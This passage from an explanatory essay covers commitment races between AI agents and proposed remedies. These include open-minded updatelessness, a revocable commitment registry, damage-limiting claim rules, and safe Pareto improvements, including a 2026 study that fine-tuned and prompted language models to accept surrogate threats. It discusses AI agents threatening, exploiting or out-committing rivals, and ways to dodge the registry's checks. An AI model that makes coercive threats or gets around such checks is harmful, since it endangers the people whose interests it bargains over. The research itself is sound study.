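Agents can also race to choose the contract. If Ann insists on a contract that uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and Bob insists on one that uses the Nash solution, both may end up with nothing. Each would therefore like to commit to their preferred contract first.

But they have less to gain from this race. If Ann can get 5 by accepting Bob's contract, insisting on her own is worthwhile only if she thinks Bob will give way more than 80 percent of the time. For committing to 9 instead of settling for 5, the threshold was 56 percent. If neither can tell which formula would result from either contract, both contracts may look equally good to each of them, which leaves them no reason to fight over which to sign. Their ignorance then helps them agree, provided each knows enough to recognise a contract the other would sign.

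Two agents may also disagree about what signing a contract would lead to. Soto points out that each judges this by methods learned from its own experience. Ann may offer a commitment that she thinks makes her cooperation easy to predict, while Bob's methods suggest that accepting it would make her more likely to defect. If Bob refuses, neither finds out who was right, because the situation they disagreed about never arises. Such disagreements are less likely when the contract is simple, but a very simple contract may not be able to handle the situations the agents face. Nesov acknowledges that a contract must reason about possible situations in enough detail to coordinate the parties, who must also be able to follow that reasoning.

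canaletto eventually found the account too abstract, and thought a general theory should grow out of particular cases that it neatly resolves. Nesov has said that it is hard to find clear arguments that programs free to reason about one another will reach any particular good result. Researchers have proved cooperation in some versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, but have struggled to say anything both meaningful and flexible about agents with different values in more general situations. To test Nesov's proposal even in the split-10 game, someone would have to write the program that studies Ann and Bob and show that neither could gain by changing what it finds.

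## Commitments that can be delayed, revised or made less costly

Nobody has yet written the kind of program that Nesov's contracts need. Four other proposals require less, and all of them let an agent commit early with some protection if the commitment turns out badly. The agent might change its policy, withdraw during a waiting period, or limit the harm from a clash with a rival.

### Changing a policy after a new idea

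The prior from which an updateless agent chooses its policy may leave out something important. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, propose a rule for an agent that later thinks of a new possibility. The agent should work out what prior it ought to have started with if it had known of that possibility, then follow the policy that looks best from that prior, among those that fit what it has already done. An agent that ignores new ideas and keeps its old policy is "closed-minded". The open-minded rule lets later thought change the policy, whereas policy selection fixes it after a set amount of thought.

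Not having thought of a possibility is different from thinking it unlikely. An agent that gives a possibility a 1 percent chance has already counted it when choosing its policy, and can use Bayes' rule to raise that figure as evidence comes in. An agent that has never thought of the possibility has to write a new prior, because its probabilities already add up to 1 without it. An agent could set aside, say, 5 percent for "something I haven't thought of", which might make it more cautious. In the discussion under *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé and colleagues agree that this is sensible, but it doesn't settle what the agent should do once a particular new idea arrives.

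In an example from Macé and colleagues, Alice plays Chicken against a driver who moves first and can predict her perfectly. She gets 0 if she goes straight and the other driver swerves, −1 if she swerves and the other driver goes straight, and −10 if they crash. A normal driver will swerve if it predicts that Alice will go straight whatever it does, so she adopts that policy. But the other driver goes straight. Alice now realizes that some drivers may go straight whatever they predict. Macé and colleagues call such a driver "crazy", but it may have committed to a standard of fairness that Alice had never considered.

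Suppose Alice decides that her prior should have given probability c to the other driver being crazy. Under that prior, going straight regardless has an expected value of −10c. Swerving whenever the other driver goes straight is worth −1, because even a normal driver would foresee it and go straight. She therefore swerves if c is above 10 percent. If c is only 5 percent, she keeps going and crashes. She can tell that the other driver must be crazy, since a normal one would have swerved, but going straight is still the better policy under her new prior. This is much like paying Omega after the coin has landed tails.

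The rule has a weakness when c is, say, 20 percent. A closed-minded Alice gets 0 from normal drivers and −10 from crazy ones, an average of −2. An open-minded Alice does better, with −1, but she now gets −1 from normal drivers too. A normal driver foresees that going straight will make her think of crazy drivers and swerve, so it goes straight. Macé and colleagues accept this kind of exploitation because Alice would have chosen to swerve anyway if she had known about both kinds of driver from the beginning. They also describe a version of the rule that keeps the old policy whenever changing it would let others exploit the agent. In this example, an agent following this version never swerves and averages −2.

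Kokotajlo thought the rule brought the race back. A rival could commit to some outlandish threat that the agent had never imagined, and the agent would notice, revise its prior and give in. Macé and colleagues replied that others can gain only by telling the agent something it would have wanted to know at the start. Kokotajlo didn't see why this was better than ordinary exploitation, but granted that a reconstructed prior may be harder to change than ordinary beliefs. If the agent has already thought of a threat, its prior doesn't change when a rival carries the threat out.

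The agent's decision therefore depends heavily on how it sets its new prior. If Alice divides her probability equally among the kinds of driver she can think of, she gives crazy drivers a probability of one half and swerves. If she instead estimates how often evolution would have produced such drivers, she might give them well below 10 percent. One popular proposal is to keep the relative probabilities of the old possibilities, but this doesn't determine how much probability the new one should get. The problem is worse for facts the agent has worked out by calculation, because there is no accepted way to set a prior over them.

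An open-minded agent can keep thinking after it commits, so an early oversight need not bind it permanently. But agents can still compete to surprise each other. An agent may also have a reason to become closed-minded if rivals can simulate a closed-minded policy more easily, since that makes the policy a more effective commitment.

### A waiting period before commitments bind

One reader objected that any way of revoking a commitment reduces its value, because a rival can commit in the meantime. The reader had raised the same doubt about the boomerang protocol, which makes everyone's commitments revocable for a while. The protocol is named after a version of the game of Chicken in which a driver throws the steering wheel out of the window, but the wheel flies back and gives the driver one last chance to catch it.

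Agents publish their commitments in a shared registry, which records when each one arrived. A blockchain or an international body might run it. The registry enforces four rules:

1. A commitment becomes binding only after a fixed delay, at its freeze time.
2. Before the freeze time, the agent sends in its final decision to keep or withdraw the commitment. It scrambles the decision so that nobody can read it, but in a way that later proves the agent didn't change it. The agent reveals the decision after the freeze time. Anyone who learns it sooner can cancel the commitment.
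3. An agent can make its decision depend on another agent's decision only if the other's freeze time comes earlier.
4. An agent with a later freeze time can allow an earlier agent to make its decision depend on the later agent's. The earlier agent may refuse.

Suppose that one second into a game of Chicken, Alice commits to going straight, and Bob does the same a second later, before he has heard about her commitment. Normally they would crash. Here they have a minute to look at the registry, which shows that Alice was first, so only Bob can make his decision depend on the other's. He decides to withdraw unless Alice does. With the payoffs used earlier, he gets 1 if she keeps her commitment and 5 if she withdraws and swerves. If he kept his commitment regardless, he would get −10 in the first case and 5 in the second, so the conditional decision is never worse. If Alice expects him to see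 this, she keeps her commitment and gets 5.

Without secrecy, Bob might announce that he was certain to go straight, hoping Alice would withdraw. Agents would then race to make that announcement.

The fourth rule lets agents improve on a hasty result. Suppose Alice gets 10 and Bob gets −20 if he swerves while she goes straight. Bob proposes instead that they both stop, that he publicly declare her the braver driver, and that he pay her 1. She would then get 11 and he would get −1. Alice won't give up her commitment unless she is sure Bob will do his part, and the rule lets her make her withdrawal conditional on his doing it. But she may turn the offer down in the hope of a better one, so they could still run out of time.

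The drivers still race to publish first. The winner gets 5 and the loser gets 1, so if both are equally likely to win, each averages 3, compared with about 2.69 in the original race. However, being first is worth 4 more than being second, so each may put a lot of effort into speed. Hasty commitments do less damage, though, because agents have the whole waiting period to study them.

The protocol also depends on almost everyone using the registry. If an agent can bind itself irrevocably somewhere else, those who follow the rules will see this and withdraw. Agents that are already good at committing therefore have a reason to stay out, and it may be easier to get everyone to agree to the protocol before they know who they will be. Even inside the registry, an agent could announce its decision and pay a trusted go-between to scramble it and submit it. Nobody else could then prove what the decision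 was and cancel the commitment. An agent that came second might also go straight anyway, to build a reputation for ruthlessness. Making everyone anonymous would prevent this, but would also destroy good reputations.

The protocol also relies on clock time, but agents that know each other only through simulation have no shared registry showing who was first. And if Alice can simulate Bob, she may know his decision however well he scrambles it.

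### Keeping a small clash small

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* advises agents to commit before they simulate any rivals, and proposes what they should commit to. Two agents claim shares of a pie without looking at each other's claims. Each wants 51 percent and is prepared to leave the other 49. If the other takes more than 49 percent, the agent destroys the excess, plus a further half a percent for every percent by which its own share falls short of 51.

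If both do this, each ends up with a share x such that

x = 49 − ½ × (51 − x),

which makes x equal to 47. Together they lose 6 percent of the pie. In the split-10 game, claims that add up to slightly more than the total would leave them with nothing.

The extra destruction is meant to discourage greed. Without it, an agent could safely claim 70 percent. It would get 70 against a rival that claimed 30, and 49 against a rival that claimed 51, which is the most that rival's claim left available. With the extra destruction on both sides, an agent that claimed 70 against 51 would get only 28.

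The rule works well only if the two claims don't add up to much more than the whole pie. The agents lose three times the excess, until nothing is left. If each claims 60 percent, they lose 60 percent of the pie, and if each claims two thirds, they lose all of it. In Kokotajlo's example of two standards of fairness, the claims were 6.25 and 5 out of 10 units. Under this rule, the two systems would get 3.75 and 2.5, a loss of more than a third of the total. Yudkowsky's rule of sometimes refusing unfair demands lost about a fifth in the same case.

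On 13 April 2025, the post's author gave the solution a 75 percent chance of working. Three days later, the author reported the possibly fatal flaw described earlier, that agents seem to lose nothing by yielding to rivals that committed blindly.

A reader thought agents had a reason to refuse even then, because refusing a rock that demands 9 punishes whoever decided to become the rock or send it. If exploiters often disguise themselves as rocks, agents will come to suspect every rock, and the disguise will stop working. The author thought this might be a better explanation of why races could end fairly, but was no longer sure that they would.

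The author still defends the narrower claim that the rule can prevent a disaster when both sides have already committed and their claims overlap a little. This would make the end of a race less dangerous, but agents would still have a reason to race. The argument also depends on superintelligent agents guessing nearly the same division, so it doesn't settle whose standard of fairness they should use.

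### Leaving the demands alone

Agents can also limit the damage when their demands conflict. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced safe Pareto improvements in 2022. These are changes to how agents bargain that leave every agent at least as well off as it would have been without the change, however the agents would have bargained. Typically, the agents make the same demands but change what happens if those demands conflict.

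Suppose Alice and Bob would go to war over land worth 10 units. The war would destroy 4 units of value, and Alice would have a 60 percent chance of winning the remaining 6. On average, she would get 3.6 and Bob 2.4. If they instead draw lots for the land with the same odds, she gets 6 on average and he gets 4. They can do this without agreeing on what is fair, and neither has to ask for less.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies agents that submit programs able to read each other's code. In the paper's example, two AI assistants arrange a meeting for their owners, who get nothing if the assistants choose different times.

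| Time both choose | First owner | Second owner |
|---|---|---|
| Slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Slot 3 | 1 | 1 |

If each owner expects the other's program to give way, each may submit a program that accepts only its owner's favourite slot, and the meeting never happens. To avoid this, each owner can place the original program inside one that renegotiates. The new program checks whether the other one also renegotiates, whether the two original programs would clash, and whether both new programs propose the same replacement. If all three are true, they use the replacement. Otherwise each does what its original program would have done. If both propose slot 3, each owner gets 1 instead of 0.

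But the two programs might propose different replacements and then compete over those. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program announce a set of replacements it would accept. The set can depend on the other program, and the two programs choose an outcome from the overlap. Under certain conditions, an owner loses nothing by also accepting replacements that give the other owner no more than that owner would get by giving in completely. Accepting these gives the other owner no reason to bargain harder, since giving in would have got them as much.

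If both owners reason this way, each is guaranteed at least the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome, which here is 1. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that renegotiation can't always guarantee more. The guarantee is most valuable when conflict is much worse than surrender. It doesn't help in the split-10 game, where a player who yields all 10 units does no worse than in a clash.

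According to *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, a summary from the Center on Long-Term Risk, the result requires agents to commit independently and to be able to trust every commitment, perhaps by reading code. They must know one another's options and payoffs. The proof also assumes that agents don't expect rivals to punish them for being willing to renegotiate.

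These are demanding conditions, and agents in a race may fail to meet several of them. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) reports unpublished work suggesting that the main argument may still hold when agents don't commit simultaneously. The agenda also says that the paper's more complex program needs repair, because it offers the fallback however hard the rival bargains, which gives the rival a reason to bargain harder. Making the offer conditional seems an easy fix, but DiGiovanni has yet to confirm that the proof works with this change.

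Agents may not always need to read each other's code. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises that others can check by watching what happens in the game. For example, two agents could agree to settle a dispute by playing a substitute game and then carrying out the result. An agent that did anything else would visibly break the agreement.

Making conflict less harmful can also tempt agents to demand more, which could leave them worse off. In the Chicken race, suppose drivers who both commit no longer crash but each get 1, the same as a driver who swerves. If they still commit with probability 2/13, their average payoff rises from about 2.69 to 2.95. But committing is now better than waiting if the other driver waits, and no worse if the other commits. Drivers who respond to this will always commit, and each will get 1, less than the average of about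 2.69 in the original race.

DiGiovanni considers two ways to rule this out. First, an agent could make the same demand whether or not its rival takes part in the arrangement. Drivers who commit without seeing each other do this automatically, but they still end up with 1. The second, stricter way is for an agent to demand only what it would have demanded if it had known that its rival would not take part. A driver who did this would still commit with probability 2/13. DiGiovanni leaves open whether agents need the stricter requirement.

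Safe Pareto improvements therefore reduce the harm from losing control of a race over demands without stopping the race, and they reduce it only if the agents don't use the extra safety to demand more.

### Teaching a language model to accept a harmless threat

Researchers have tried to build one kind of safe Pareto improvement, called a surrogate goal, into language models. Suppose Alice threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking Bob's business unless he leaves a market. Bob has handed the decision to an AI agent and told it to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about the adverts. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, which costs her the same and is just as likely to work. If Bob's agent refuses and she burns it, Bob loses nothing.

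In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested four ways of giving a model a surrogate goal, using 101 scenarios. Each scenario had an ordinary threat, an equally costly threat to burn money, and a pointless threat, such as one to spend the money on baking pineapple pizzas. They sampled 20 responses per scenario to estimate how often a model gave in. A method succeeded if the model gave in to the burning threat as often as it gave in to the ordinary threat without the method.

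The two best methods were fine-tuning (further training) on sample responses and dividing the task into three prompts. They worked about equally well, and much better than explaining the goal in the prompt. In the three-prompt method, the model decided whether a scenario contained a threat to burn money, rewrote any such threat as an ordinary one, and then responded to the new version without seeing the original.

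The goal should affect only how the model responds to threats. A model that also tried to stop people from burning money when there was no threat would be of little use to Bob. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore added 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn for reasons other than a threat, along with standard tests of ability and truthfulness. The three-prompt method had the fewest side effects, because it leaves the model's response unchanged when it finds no threat to burn money. Fine-tuning and simple prompting had strong side effects in some of the tests.

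The experiment shows that a model can imitate its own response to a different threat. The goal protects Bob only if Alice believes this and switches threats, and the experiment doesn't show that she would. Oesterheld and colleagues also had to adjust the models' ordinary behaviour first, because some models seemed inclined never to give in, while others often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. They did the fine-tuning in April 2024 on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that newer ones have long since surpassed.

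### The 2026 research agenda

DiGiovanni's agenda, which the Center on Long-Term Risk published in April 2026, is mainly about keeping these options open. DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but does not consider this nearly certain. A system or its developers might first make a crude commitment that rules these improvements out. For example, a developer might forbid an AI system from changing its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could approve a change, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal. The developer could avoid this by adding a narrow exception to the rule.

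The agenda includes plans to test whether current models make such mistakes. The tests would look for models that recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer ones, including when a user asks for one. They would also look for models that overlook a safe Pareto improvement when one is clearly advisable, misunderstand the definition, or make a high-stakes decision without using their available time and tools to learn more. The tests would start with simple conversations and move on to negotiations between models that delegate to other models. DiGiovanni wants the tests to find unambiguous failures, because refusing a safe Pareto improvement can sometimes be reasonable.

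*Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes a workflow for the first tests and a rough standard for a clear failure. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* reports initial work on these tests and says that a shortage of researchers is slowing progress on the agenda. Even clear results might not carry over to future systems, according to the agenda.

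According to the agenda, a surrogate goal may also work only if an agent adopts it before making any other bargaining commitments. An agent that already has the goal cares about the threats it will face, which gives it a reason not to provoke them with excessive demands. If its makers fix the demands before giving it the goal, they can ask for more, knowing that the threats won't hurt them. So even this remedy may need an early commitment, though one meant to leave rivals no worse off.

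*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, June 2026) lets agents commit at different times and in stages. An agent might hand its later decisions to a successor with a surrogate goal, but wait until it has learned more before choosing a complete bargaining program. While Alice waits, however, Bob might commit to a high demand to try to influence her choice. She could deter him by refusing to receive any news of his commitments until she has made her own. DiGiovanni notes that this is risky because Bob might do the same. Each would then be blocking news of the other's commitments while expecting the other to receive news of its own.
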